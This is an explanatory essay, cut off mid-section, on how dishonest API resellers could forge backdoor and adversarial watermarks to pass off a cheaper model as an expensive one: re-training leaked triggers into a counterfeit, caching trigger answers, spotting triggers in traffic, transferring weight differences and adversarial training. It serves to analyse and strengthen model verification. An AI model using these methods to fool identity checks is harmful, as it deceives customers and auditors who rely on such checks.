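# Why backdoor and adversarial watermarks can be forged by a dishonest model provider, and what could prevent it

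## What a check on a model provider has to prove

Model substitution means selling access to one AI model and answering the customer's requests with another. Customers usually reach a model through an API, which takes a request over the internet and returns the model's answer, and whoever runs the API decides which model answers. Researchers have built several kinds of check that identify a model from its answers alone. Many of these were developed from methods for proving that a model was stolen, and they work poorly against substitution because a provider that knows how such a check works can often train a cheaper model to pass it.

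*Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic case. A company tells its users that its service runs a well-known model that performs well (the claimed model), but it actually runs a cheaper one (the counterfeit model). The company keeps the difference in cost, and the claimed model gets the blame for the counterfeit model's mistakes. The incentive can be large. In March 2026, a million input tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.00 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 on Qwen3.5-9B, according to *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

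The check involves three parties. The owner built the claimed model, and the provider runs the API and is the suspect. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or the owner, tests the API. The owner and provider are sometimes the same company, but the harder cases involve resellers between the two. The verifier has only black-box access, meaning it can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or the machine the model runs on.

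Asking a model for its name does not prove which model it is. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that about 300 attempts by users to make models released under codenames identify themselves produced no credible answer, and that locally run models of the same family wrongly gave their name as Claude. A provider can also put any name in the hidden instructions sent with each request.

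### Watermarks and fingerprints

A verifier therefore needs some behaviour that identifies the model. This can be a watermark, which the owner adds to the model, or a fingerprint, which the model already has and the verifier finds without changing the model.

The classic watermark uses a backdoor, a response trained into the model that appears only on chosen inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and trained an image classifier to answer with those labels. The images and their labels form the trigger set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the watermarked classifier gave the expected label for all 100 trigger images, while a classifier without the watermark did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.81% with the watermark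 and 93.42% without.

Other checks use adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change a model's output. To make one, an attacker takes an input x and looks for the small change r that minimises

L(F(x + r), y′) + α‖r‖

where F is the model, y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, L measures how far the model's output is from that label, and α sets the penalty on large changes. Models differ in where they go wrong, so their answers on such inputs can serve as a fingerprint. An owner can also alter those answers by adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with the outputs it should give. The result is an adversarial watermark.

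### A suspect who wants to pass

Zhao and colleagues also describe a second kind of dishonesty, in which the provider runs the valuable model A and presents it as its own invention, B. Most watermarking research addresses this case. The owner sends the trigger set to the suspected service, and if it returns the expected answers, the owner has evidence of theft. The thief wants the test to fail and will retrain or compress the model to try to remove the watermark, so researchers measure how well watermarks survive these changes. Adi and colleagues trained a watermarked classifier further on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, and it still gave the expected label on every trigger image.

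In a substitution case, the provider has a cheap model without the mark and wants to add the mark so that the model passes the test. Durability doesn't prevent this, because it only makes a mark hard to remove. The ease of marking, which owners value, even helps the provider. When Adi and colleagues added the trigger set to a classifier that had already finished training, it learned all 100 answers and kept 93.65% accuracy on ordinary images.

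The consequences of the two kinds of error are also reversed, because an accidental match in a theft case leads to a false accusation, while in a provider check it lets a guilty company pass.

Zhao and colleagues expect their own watermark to cover both cases, because a service that falsely claims to run A would return no evidence of A's mark. This holds only if the provider cannot make B produce that evidence. A verifier therefore needs a test that resists counterfeiting, meaning that only the claimed model can pass it. This property is easy to confuse with others that researchers have defined and sometimes proved, partly because the word "forgery" covers at least three different acts.

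### Three things called forgery

One is a false ownership claim, where someone accuses an innocent company of using a stolen model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this. The accuser trains its own model on data similar to the company's, then makes adversarial examples that fool this model and several others trained independently. Adversarial examples often transfer, so an image that fools these models will probably fool the company's model in the same way. The accuser registers the examples with a secure timestamp before the company's model exists, and later presents them to a judge as the trigger set of a watermark.

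The judge compares the share of matching answers with a threshold. On CIFAR-10, under the scheme of Adi and colleagues, a victim model with a different architecture and different training data matched 94.3% of the false trigger set. The threshold was 29% when the judge averaged over independent models and stolen copies, and 48% when the judge set it by the worst-matching stolen copy. The attack also worked on Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, which matched 68.4% against thresholds of 42.4% and 59%. At the averaged threshold, false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested, on all three datasets. Making the false CIFAR-10 trigger set took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's helper models. Adversarial training of the victim model reduced the match to 32.5%, still above the averaged threshold of 29%, and lowered the model's ordinary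 accuracy by about three points.

In this attack, the accuser is dishonest and the accused provider is innocent, but the finding also applies to checks on providers. If unrelated models pass a trigger set, a provider can pass the check with a counterfeit model without any effort. Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that also works here, in which the judge trains several independent models and rejects any trigger set that would identify all of them as stolen. A verifier can likewise run a proposed test on unrelated models before trusting it.

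A forger can also add a second watermark to a model that already has one, so that two parties can each show a working trigger set. Adi and colleagues call this ownership piracy. They trained a marked classifier on a second set of 100 trigger images, then trained it further. The original watermark survived, but accuracy on the newer trigger set fell sharply. Liu and colleagues point out that timestamps settle such disputes anyway, because a pirate can mark the model only after obtaining it, so the owner's registration has the earlier date.

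A provider check has to detect a counterfeit model that passes the owner's test. The provider agrees that model A belongs to its owner and claims to be serving it. There is only one trigger set, and it is genuine. Proving when it was created doesn't help, because the provider is lying about which model is answering.

### What unforgeability means in Adi et al.

Adi and colleagues gave formal security definitions for watermarking, including one called unforgeability. A reader choosing a check could easily mistake it for the property just described.

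The scheme has three algorithms. KeyGen produces a secret marking key, mk, which contains the trigger set, and a public verification key, vk, which contains commitments to it. The commitments hide the trigger set and prevent the owner from changing it later. Mark trains the trigger set into a model M and returns the marked model M̂. Verify takes both keys and a model, and outputs 1 if the trigger labels are wrong, the trigger set matches the commitments, and the model gives the trigger labels on all but a small fraction of the set.

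Unforgeability is then a game:

1. The owner generates mk and vk and produces the marked model M̂.
2. The adversary receives M̂ and vk, but not mk. It outputs a model M̃ and a marking key m̃k of its own.
3. The adversary wins if Verify(m̃k, vk, M̃) = 1.

A scheme is unforgeable if every adversary with realistic computing time has only a negligible chance of winning. To win, the adversary must supply a marking key that opens the owner's commitments, and the commitment scheme makes that infeasible. So an outsider who has read the public key cannot pose as the owner.

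The problem of a dishonest provider can be written in the same form. The owner generates the keys and the marked model as before. The provider outputs a model M′ other than the claimed one, and wins if Verify(mk, vk, M′) = 1. The verifier now supplies the genuine key for the last step. The provider never has to open a commitment or invent a key, so the cryptography that defeats the attacker in the first game does not constrain the provider in the second. Only the last of the three conditions in Verify concerns the model, and any model that gives the right labels on the trigger set meets it.

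The table sets this requirement beside the three adversarial games that Adi and colleagues define.

| Property | What the adversary hands in | When the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial ownership | Keys chosen before seeing the model | They verify on someone else's marked model |
| Unremovability | A model as accurate as the original | The owner's key no longer verifies on it |
| Unforgeability | A model and a new marking key | The new key verifies with the owner's public key |
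| Resistance to counterfeiting | A model other than the claimed one | The owner's own key verifies on it |

False ownership claims are attacks on non-trivial ownership. Adi and colleagues proved this property, but their proof assumes that, whichever inputs an adversary picks, a model rarely errs on ordinary ones and answers at random on meaningless ones. Liu and colleagues violated this assumption by picking inputs on which models make the same errors.

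Keeping the marking key secret protects indirectly against counterfeits, but only until the provider learns the trigger set. Adi and colleagues say that once someone has run Verify, the key is known and an adversary can retrain a model on the trigger set. They do not count this as a drawback, because in a theft case a trusted judge runs the test. That protection is missing from a check on a provider, where the trigger inputs reach the provider as ordinary requests. A provider that picks them out can get the expected answers by sending the same inputs to the genuine model A. It can then pass the check with a counterfeit, even though the unforgeability proof is still correct.

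### Evidence that substitution happens

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public audit. It covers shadow APIs, which resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google without documenting where the answers come from, often in regions the official sellers do not serve. The researchers traced the addresses called by code published with papers at two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other users of the same addresses. They found 17 services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

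Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the services in depth. All three offered the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints (one per model per service). The team asked each endpoint and the official API the same questions and averaged the results over three runs. It also used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of queries and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

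Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. Some resellers' models were also much less accurate than the official versions. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one reseller's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points below the official one. Price had no measurable relation to the loss of accuracy.

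The widely repeated figure of 45.83% is the share of endpoints that failed a fingerprint test, and failing that test does not mean an endpoint served a cheaper model. Four of the eleven mismatches do not look like downgrades. Two endpoints sold as small GPT models matched the larger versions, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer 2.5 Flash.

In other cases the fingerprint and the benchmark scores conflict. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their AIME scores were only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute may keep pace with the claimed model on standard tasks. That is hard to believe for competition mathematics, where another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.33% in the same audit. A false match or a third model seems more likely. The reverse happened with Gemini 2.5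 Flash, which matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers but lost more than half its accuracy on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

The fingerprint wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time when Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not. Fang and colleagues got a much worse result, with LLMmap rejecting 5 of 16 endpoints that were serving exactly the advertised model. When they varied the instructions, the sampling settings and the use of retrieved documents, as ordinary businesses do, it rejected 19 of 30. These numbers may overstate LLMmap's error rate, because Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had adapted LLMmap to the task themselves. Still, at a rate of 5 in 16, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints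 would be expected to fail, and Zhang and colleagues found eleven failures.

Honest providers can get different outputs from the same model because they configure it differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists differences in temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), repetition penalties, and default instructions that the customer never sees. Providers seldom document these choices. Even a model developer's own endpoint turned out to apply a repetition-related penalty of about 1.5. A mismatch with one reference copy is therefore weak evidence of fraud by itself.

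The case for substitution is strongest when several kinds of evidence support it. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner, which lost 38.89 points on AIME, matched the fingerprint of the cheaper DeepSeek-Chat, and its answers also failed a separate statistical comparison with the official model's. Even then, Zhang and colleagues say the evidence supports a mismatch between the advertised and observed models but does not establish the operator's intent.

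Other measurements also found substituted models, but at a lower rate. Fang and colleagues ask obscure factual questions to which the official model gives a stable answer, right or wrong, and count how often a reseller's endpoint disagrees. In the 30 trials where LLMmap raised 19 false alarms, this method raised none. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, though two of the seven were close to the decision threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the sample. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed the test on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface.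 They also report silent substitutions, as well as bills that didn't match the announced prices.

A provider can also swap the model for only a fraction of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution" and uses "substitution" only for swapping the model on all requests. Dilution is hard to catch with a short test. If a provider diverts one request in ten at random, a test of ten queries has about a 35% chance of reaching only the genuine model. With 200 requests, the method in *API-TAIL* detected diversion at that rate with probability at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings tried.

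A passed check is even weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues take it to mean only that they found no evidence of substitution during the test period, and they note that a close enough imitation could pass both of their identity tests. They audited the resellers without warning, and nothing in the audit indicates that any of them had prepared for the fingerprint queries. Providers now have more reason to prepare, because websites that test resellers for substitution have appeared and several resellers have put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages.

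## Checking with a planted backdoor, and training the same backdoor into another model

A provider that obtains a backdoor watermark's trigger set can train the same backdoor into a counterfeit model, using the method the owner used on the claimed model. The check therefore works only if the provider doesn't know the triggers.

### How the check works

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, compared eleven backdoor schemes for image classifiers. The schemes share one procedure and differ in how the owner makes the trigger images or chooses their labels:

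1. The owner collects or makes a set of trigger inputs.
2. The owner assigns each trigger a label that an ordinary model would be unlikely to give it.
3. The owner trains the model on the ordinary training data and the trigger set together.
4. Later, the verifier sends the trigger inputs to the API and records the answers.
5. The verifier counts the answers that match the assigned labels, and accepts the model if the count reaches a threshold.

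Adi and colleagues used abstract pictures as triggers. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) lists other options, including photographs with added text or random noise and pictures unrelated to the model's task. For a language model, the trigger is a prompt. In the usual method, described in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the owner fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on pairs of a secret prompt and a response, then later sends the prompt to the suspected service and checks whether it returns that response.

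Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, write the training step as one quantity to minimise:

E_D[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E_T[L(f(t), y_t)]

Here f is the model, D is the ordinary data with inputs x and correct labels y, and T is the trigger set with inputs t and assigned labels y_t. L measures how far an answer is from its label, E takes the average, and λ sets how much the triggers count. In practice the owner trains on a mix of the two kinds of data. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each batch of 100 CIFAR training images, which worked better than adding four or eight.

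The threshold is usually well below 100% because these checks come from theft cases, where a thief may have changed the model. When Adi and colleagues retrained a marked CIFAR-10 classifier on STL-10, another collection of photographs, it still gave the assigned label on 72% of the triggers. A marked CIFAR-100 classifier retrained the same way did so on 62%, so a 90% threshold would have missed both.

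A provider check needs less tolerance than a theft check, since an honest provider serves the claimed model more or less as the owner released it. A verifier who borrows a low threshold from the theft literature needlessly makes the check easier to pass. No threshold solves the related problem of compression. Ngo and colleagues say a good watermark should survive compression, so a provider that serves a compressed copy of the claimed model will probably pass without forging anything, although the customer gets a cheaper and possibly worse model.

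### The odds for an unrelated model

Suppose the trigger set has 100 inputs, the model chooses among 10 labels, the owner assigned the trigger labels at random, and the threshold is 60 matches. A model that has never seen the triggers has a one in ten chance of matching each of them. This holds even if the model has odd habits, such as calling every abstract picture a frog, because the owner drew the labels without reference to it. The number of matches then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of passing is

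P = Σ C(100, m) · 0.1^m · 0.9^(100 − m), summed over m from 60 to 100,

where C(100, m) is the number of ways to choose m triggers out of 100. The result is about 2 in 10³⁴. Such a model would match 10 triggers on average, which is close to what experiments find. An unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier matched 9.2% of the triggers used by Hu and colleagues. The unmarked classifiers of Adi and colleagues matched 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and none on ImageNet, which has about 1,000.

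The more labels a model has, the more wrong answers the owner can accept when checking for the watermark. With only two labels, an unrelated model would match 50 triggers on average and would reach 60 about 3% of the time. *DAWN* (2019), a watermarking scheme aimed at copied models, uses the same binomial calculation for a model with 256 labels and a trigger set of 70. The verifier can accept wrong answers on 80% of the triggers and still keep an unrelated model's chance of passing below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

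These figures are correct, but they are only the odds that a model passes when nobody has tried to make it pass. They don't apply to a model whose provider has trained it on the triggers.

### The same training, applied to a counterfeit

In Lee and colleagues' general algorithm, the owner supplies a training set and some source images for making triggers, and gets back a marked model. The claimed model is the output, not an input. The quantity that Hu and colleagues minimise doesn't take the claimed model as an input either, where f can be any trainable model.

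Re-embedding therefore needs no new technique. The owner has already carried out steps 1 and 2, so the provider takes the finished trigger set and carries out step 3 on its cheap model. When the verifier carries out steps 4 and 5, the cheap model gives the assigned labels, and the count is the same as it would be for the claimed model. A better scoring rule would not help, because any rule that looks only at the answers must give the same result for two models that answer the test inputs identically.

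Adi and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they watermarked one CIFAR-10 classifier during its original training and another afterwards. Both classifiers gave the assigned label for every trigger, so a verifier with the trigger set could not tell which of the two models they were querying.

The provider also has an easier job than the owner, because its mark doesn't have to last. Hu and colleagues made triggers by rotating 250 photographs from one class and giving them random labels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier learned 92.27% of these labels, but after 60 more rounds of ordinary training it gave the assigned label for only 16.13% of the triggers. That makes this a bad watermark for an owner worried about theft, but a provider that controls the counterfeit model can stop training once the model has learned the mark.

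*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), which studies a different kind of forgery for language models, sets two conditions besides passing the test: the cheap model must stay about as useful as it was, and the training must make economic sense. Re-embedding seems to meet both. The abstract triggers of Adi and colleagues hardly affected ordinary accuracy, while the rotated photographs lowered it by 2.28 points, probably because they look like pictures the model has to classify correctly. The provider pays for the training once and saves on every request afterwards. At the March 2026 prices quoted earlier, a reseller that charged for Claude Opus 4.6 and served Qwen3.5-9B would save $4,950 on every billion input tokens.

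Some providers cannot train the counterfeit model, for example because they buy access to it through another company's API. They can instead store known triggers with the expected answers, and return the stored answer whenever a request matches a trigger. Against a fixed trigger set, this works as well as re-embedding the backdoor, but it fails if the verifier alters the inputs slightly.

### When the provider knows only some of the triggers

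A provider may have only part of the trigger set. Suppose it knows k of the 100 triggers and trains its model to answer all of them correctly. It still has a one in ten chance on each of the others, so the expected number of matches is

k + 0.1 × (100 − k) = 10 + 0.9k.

This reaches the threshold of 60 when k is 56. The chance of passing rises steeply as k approaches that number.

| Triggers known | Expected matches | Chance of reaching 60 |
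|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 2 in 10³⁴ |
| 20 | 28 | about 2 in 10¹⁹ |
| 40 | 46 | about 8 in 10 million |
| 50 | 55 | about 2.5% |
| 56 | 60.4 | about 65% |
| 60 | 64 | certain |

A fair number of triggers can leak before the check becomes useless. With 40 leaked, a counterfeit still almost never passes. With 50 leaked it passes one time in forty, and with 60 it always passes. A verifier who does not know how many triggers have leaked cannot tell which case applies.

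Raising the threshold makes forgery somewhat harder. If verification requires 95 matches, the provider must know 95 triggers before it can expect to pass. Under the lenient setting from *DAWN*, about 14 correct answers out of 70 are enough, so a provider needs to know only about 14 triggers. This leniency helps catch model thieves, but it also makes forgery easier. A provider that has the whole trigger set can meet any threshold the claimed model can meet.

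### Memorised triggers and shared patterns

The table assumes that knowing some triggers gives no help with the rest. Whether this is true depends on how the owner made them.

Adi and colleagues chose their abstract pictures and labels at random, so that a leaked trigger would reveal nothing about the others. A model has to memorise each pair separately. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) compares the answer of a model that has never seen such a picture to the roll of a die with one side per label. A provider that knows 40 of these triggers can still only guess the labels of the other 60 at random.

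In other schemes, the owner puts the same logo, patch or line on many ordinary photographs and gives them all the same label. The model learns a rule, roughly "if the patch is there, answer 'automobile'", and applies it to photographs it has never seen. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, tested eight such patterns, including a small block in the lower right corner and a thick black line across the top. They put each pattern on a tenth of the training images, and the trained models then gave the target label for 81.0% to 100% of marked test images.

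This ability to generalise lets an honest verifier stamp the pattern on new photographs for every test instead of repeating inputs. It also helps a forger, who can compare a few marked photographs, notice the block in the corner, and make as many training examples as needed. In the worked example, a provider that learned the pattern from five triggers could expect about 81 matches out of 100 instead of 14.5, even at the lowest success rate that Li and colleagues measured, and its model would pass comfortably.

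New test images therefore provide no security if they all carry an old pattern. A verifier who claims to use a fresh test every time should be able to say which part is new. A shared pattern also invalidates the binomial calculation, because the model's answers are no longer independent. A model that happens to associate a black line with the target label will match on many triggers at once.

Individually memorised triggers are safer against partial leaks, but an owner can add only a limited number. Each one uses some of the model's capacity, and Adi and colleagues warn that an owner cannot keep adding backdoors without damaging accuracy. An owner can also generate triggers from a secret cryptographic key, but that approach has its own assumptions.

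### How triggers reach the provider

The most direct way for a provider to get the triggers is from what the owner publishes. The commitments that Adi and colleagues publish hide the trigger set, so they are harmless in themselves. But in a variant meant for public verification, the owner opens a random selection of about half the commitments so that outsiders can confirm that the labels are wrong, which makes those triggers public. Because the owner chose the triggers independently, the opened ones give no information about the rest, but the verifier must leave them out of the count. If a verifier used all 100 triggers after opening 50, a provider would start with an expected 55 matches.

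A check intended for ordinary customers has a similar weakness, since the provider can pose as a customer. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) proposes a service that sells test inputs and expected answers to anyone who has bought access to the API. Its analysis assumes that a dishonest provider has collected some of these. A fixed trigger set would not stay useful for long under this arrangement.

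Testing also leaks the triggers, because the provider can log the verifier's requests. The provider must still find the triggers among its ordinary traffic, but this is easy if they are unusual pictures. Hitaj and Mancini trained a small network to separate abstract, computer-generated images from photographs. It reused features from an existing image classifier, and each pass through its training data took under two seconds on a laptop. Across five versions, its accuracy was between 92.97% and 95.81%. At that rate a provider would find more than 90 of 100 abstract triggers, far above the 56 it needs. The detector would also flag some ordinary photographs by mistake, but the provider can ask the genuine model about all the flagged images and train on every answer, because the answers to ordinary photographs won't harm its own model. Triggers that resemble normal requests, such as slightly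 rotated photographs, are harder to find this way.

The first test of a provider that has had no chance to prepare is still good evidence, but a verifier shouldn't trust a second test with the same triggers. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors and releasing a different one for each test, which limits the number of tests to the number of backdoors the model can hold.

A third route requires the model's weights, and does not involve the triggers at all. Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights. Someone who has the model both with and without the mark can subtract one set of weights from the other and add the difference to a third model:

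new weights = other model's weights + (marked weights − unmarked weights)

*Fingerprint Vector* (2024) introduced this so that owners, who may have dozens of variants of one language model, wouldn't have to train the mark into each. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a second version, in which the owner trains the mark once into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and then merges the adapter into other models. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) develops this version.

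A dishonest provider could use a tool for transferring a mark to counterfeit one, without knowing any trigger or expected answer. But the provider needs either the adapter or both versions of the weights, which rules out models that their owners never release. The receiving model must also have a similar architecture or starting weights, because *Fingerprint Vector* works across variants of a common base model. A provider could use it to pass off one variant as another, but could not add the weight difference of a large model to a much smaller one, because their weights have different dimensions.

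### Recovering a pattern from published data

Triggers can also leak through training data, which is where *Forging the Unforgeable* is most relevant. It studies disputes over datasets. The owner of a public dataset marks some of the images with a pattern and changes their labels to a single target. Any model trained on the data picks up the backdoor, so the owner can later query a suspect model to show that someone used the data without permission. The forger here is the accused company, which follows three steps to produce evidence that confuses the case.

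First, it searches the dataset for marked images. Li and colleagues did this with frequency analysis, which looks for the unusual fine-grained signals that an added pattern leaves in an image. On CIFAR-10 the method was 90.2% accurate for BadNets, the simplest kind of patch, and 99.1% to 100% accurate for the other five kinds of mark, including 100% for one designed to be invisible to people.

Next, the company feeds the marked images to its own model and reads the target label. Finally, it trains a small generator to produce a new pattern that looks different from the original but has the same effect. Training rewards the generator when the accused model responds the same way to both patterns, and when a clean model does too. The training took 500 rounds on a single graphics processor.

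The forged patterns produced the target label 86.9% to 100% of the time, compared with 81.0% to 100% for the originals. When the API returned probabilities, the statistical tests had the same outcomes for the forged patterns as for the originals. The tests were weaker when the API returned only labels, and for one pattern on one model they detected neither the original nor the forgery. Li and colleagues say the forgeries get worse if the detection step falls below about 80% accuracy.

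The success rates of 86.9% to 100% come from attacks in which the accused model already carried the owner's backdoor and the forger found a second pattern that triggers it. A dishonest provider would instead have to make a second model respond to the original pattern. So these rates don't measure how often a provider could forge a check, and the timestamps that Li and colleagues recommend as a remedy would not expose a counterfeit model.

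The detection result does carry over. If an owner marks a model through a public dataset, a provider can probably find the marked images and learn the pattern. The provider may not even need to find them, because a dataset watermark is meant to mark every model trained on the data, including a cheap model the provider trains on the same dataset. A provider can't do this when the owner keeps the training data private, as most sellers of expensive models do.

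### Evidence for re-embedding

No published experiment appears to train a cheaper model on an expensive model's trigger set and report how often the cheaper model passes. Wang and colleagues state that a malicious provider can embed the same backdoor, but the experiment of their own that they cite tested sensitive samples instead. These are images altered so that small changes in a model's weights will change its answer. The attacker trained a compressed classifier on leaked samples, 1,000 for each class, and the classifier then passed more than 80% of the sensitive samples. This shows that a cheaper model can learn to pass a check, but it does not measure how often one would pass a backdoor check.

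The gap in the literature probably exists because researchers have focused mostly on theft. Lee and colleagues gathered six kinds of existing attack on backdoor watermarks and criticised earlier researchers for testing too few of them. All six involve a stolen model, and either hide the owner's mark or make a rival claim of ownership. None is an attempt to make a different model pass the owner's test.

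The case for re-embedding therefore rests on how the check is built, with some indirect support from experiments. Adi and colleagues made one trigger set work in two separately trained classifiers, though both had the same architecture. Li and colleagues trained two different architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on the same marked data, and both learned all eight patterns. Their ordinary accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points lower than that of unmarked models. The experiments did not test replacing one model with a cheaper one, but they are evidence against the idea that a backdoor belongs to one particular model.

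The argument is weakest for small language models. An image classifier can easily memorise 100 labels, but a small language model might struggle to memorise thousands of long, arbitrary responses, or might start giving them in answer to ordinary questions. An owner could try planting more triggers than a small model can learn. The claimed model would also have to learn them all without losing quality, and the verifier would have to send enough of them to tell the two models apart. Until someone runs that experiment, a verifier has no good reason to assume that a small model cannot learn the planted responses.

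## Checking with adversarial examples, and defeating the check by adversarial training

A backdoor watermark relies on wrong answers that a model has memorised. Other checks use inputs close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the answer. Two separately trained models seldom have the same boundary, so it can identify a model. But training moves the boundary, and a provider that has the test inputs can train a counterfeit model on them until it gives the same answers as the claimed model.

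### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, built a watermark from adversarial examples and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits. It works as follows:

1. The owner takes pictures that the model classifies correctly and alters each one, using x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)). Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and J is the model's error on it. The formula moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error.
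2. The owner sorts the altered pictures. "True adversaries" now fool the model. "False adversaries" have moved towards the boundary but still get the correct label.
3. The owner picks 50 of each. These 100 pictures and their correct labels form a secret key, which does the job of a trigger set.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model until it labels all 100 correctly.
5. The verifier later sends the 100 pictures to a suspected service and counts the wrong labels.

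Step 4 shifts the boundary just enough to bring the true adversaries back to the correct side, while the false adversaries keep the rest of the boundary in place. Le Merrer and colleagues rejected two simpler designs. Any accurate model would pass a test made of ordinary pictures with correct labels, and teaching a model wrong labels for ordinary pictures would damage it.

To set the pass mark, they assume that an unmarked model is equally likely to put each key picture on either side of the boundary. They use the same binomial calculation as for a backdoor check and require such a model's chance of passing to be below 5%. The service passes if it makes fewer than 42 errors, which gives an unmarked model about a 4.4% chance of passing. This limit is far looser than the one in the backdoor example, but a marked model makes no errors, so a provider check can be stricter. A limit of 20 errors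 would reduce that chance to about 6 in 10 billion.

Real models do not answer at random, however. Before step 4, the owner's unmarked model already labels the 50 false adversaries correctly, and it needs only nine more correct answers to pass. Le Merrer and colleagues ran the test on unmarked networks of three designs. Some passed when ε was 0.025 or 0.1, but none passed when it was 0.5. The researchers advise owners to choose a large ε so that the pictures are hard enough to fool other models.

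### Marking a model is the same as hardening it

Because the expected labels are the correct ones, step 4 is adversarial training, a connection Le Merrer and colleagues point out themselves. Developers use adversarial training to make models harder to fool, even when they aren't adding a watermark. So passing the check shows that a model classifies some difficult pictures correctly, which many models could learn to do.

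A provider that has the key can repeat step 4 on its counterfeit model. The training takes little compute, since the key is tiny compared with an ordinary training set, and it does little harm to the model's accuracy. Training on a key of 100 pictures reduced the accuracy of one of the three networks by 0.8% on average and that of another by almost nothing. These averages may slightly understate the loss, because the researchers discarded keys that took too long to learn.

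A provider without the key can make its own adversarial examples and train on them. Suppose this raises the share of key pictures that its model labels correctly from 50% to 60%. If the pictures are independent, the chance of passing rises from 4.4% to about 62%, and it is more than 99% if the share reaches 70%. Adversarial training adds matches here because the verifier expects correct labels. In the false ownership claims that Liu and colleagues studied, it sharply reduced matches because the accuser expected wrong labels.

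A model that its developer hardened for ordinary security reasons might also pass the check by accident. A large ε doesn't solve this problem, because it works only as long as other models misclassify the pictures, and adversarial training is designed to prevent those errors.

Le Merrer and colleagues don't report testing an unmarked network after adversarial training. In their closest experiment, they trained marked networks further on 1,000 new adversarial pictures to see whether a thief could erase the mark. The networks then made between 18 and 37 errors on the key, on average, depending on their design. Because these networks had already learned the key, we can't infer from their scores how an unmarked network would do after adversarial training. But the errors show that training on one set of adversarial examples can cause mistakes on another, so general adversarial training is a less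 certain way to forge the mark than training on the key.

Le Merrer and colleagues nearly stated resistance to counterfeiting as a goal. Their list of ideal properties says that every model other than the marked one must disagree with it on at least one key input. No finite key can achieve this against all possible models, because a different model can always match the marked model's answers on the key and differ on some other input. They relaxed the requirement to a count of errors and tested it only on models that nobody had trained to pass. They also say that the owner must keep the key secret because someone who has it could undo the mark, but that person could also copy the mark.

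A compressed copy can pass the check, as with backdoor watermarks. A convolutional network with three quarters of its weights set to zero averaged fewer than four errors on the key and kept 98.3% accuracy.

### Boundary points from an unchanged model

An owner can avoid retraining by recording where the model's boundary already lies. This is the approach of Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, whose fingerprint is a set of 100 points near the boundary, with the labels that the claimed model gives them. To find each point, the owner picks two labels, i and j, starts from an image that the model labels i, and searches for the x that minimises

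max(0, Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + max(0, Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x)).

Z is the score the model gives each label before it chooses the highest, and t is the highest-scoring label other than i and j. The first part reaches zero when j scores at least k higher than i. The second reaches zero when no third label scores higher than i. The search stops when both are zero, at a point just past the boundary between i and j. A larger k puts the point further from the boundary. Altered copies of the claimed model are then more likely to give the point the same label as the original does, but so are unrelated models.

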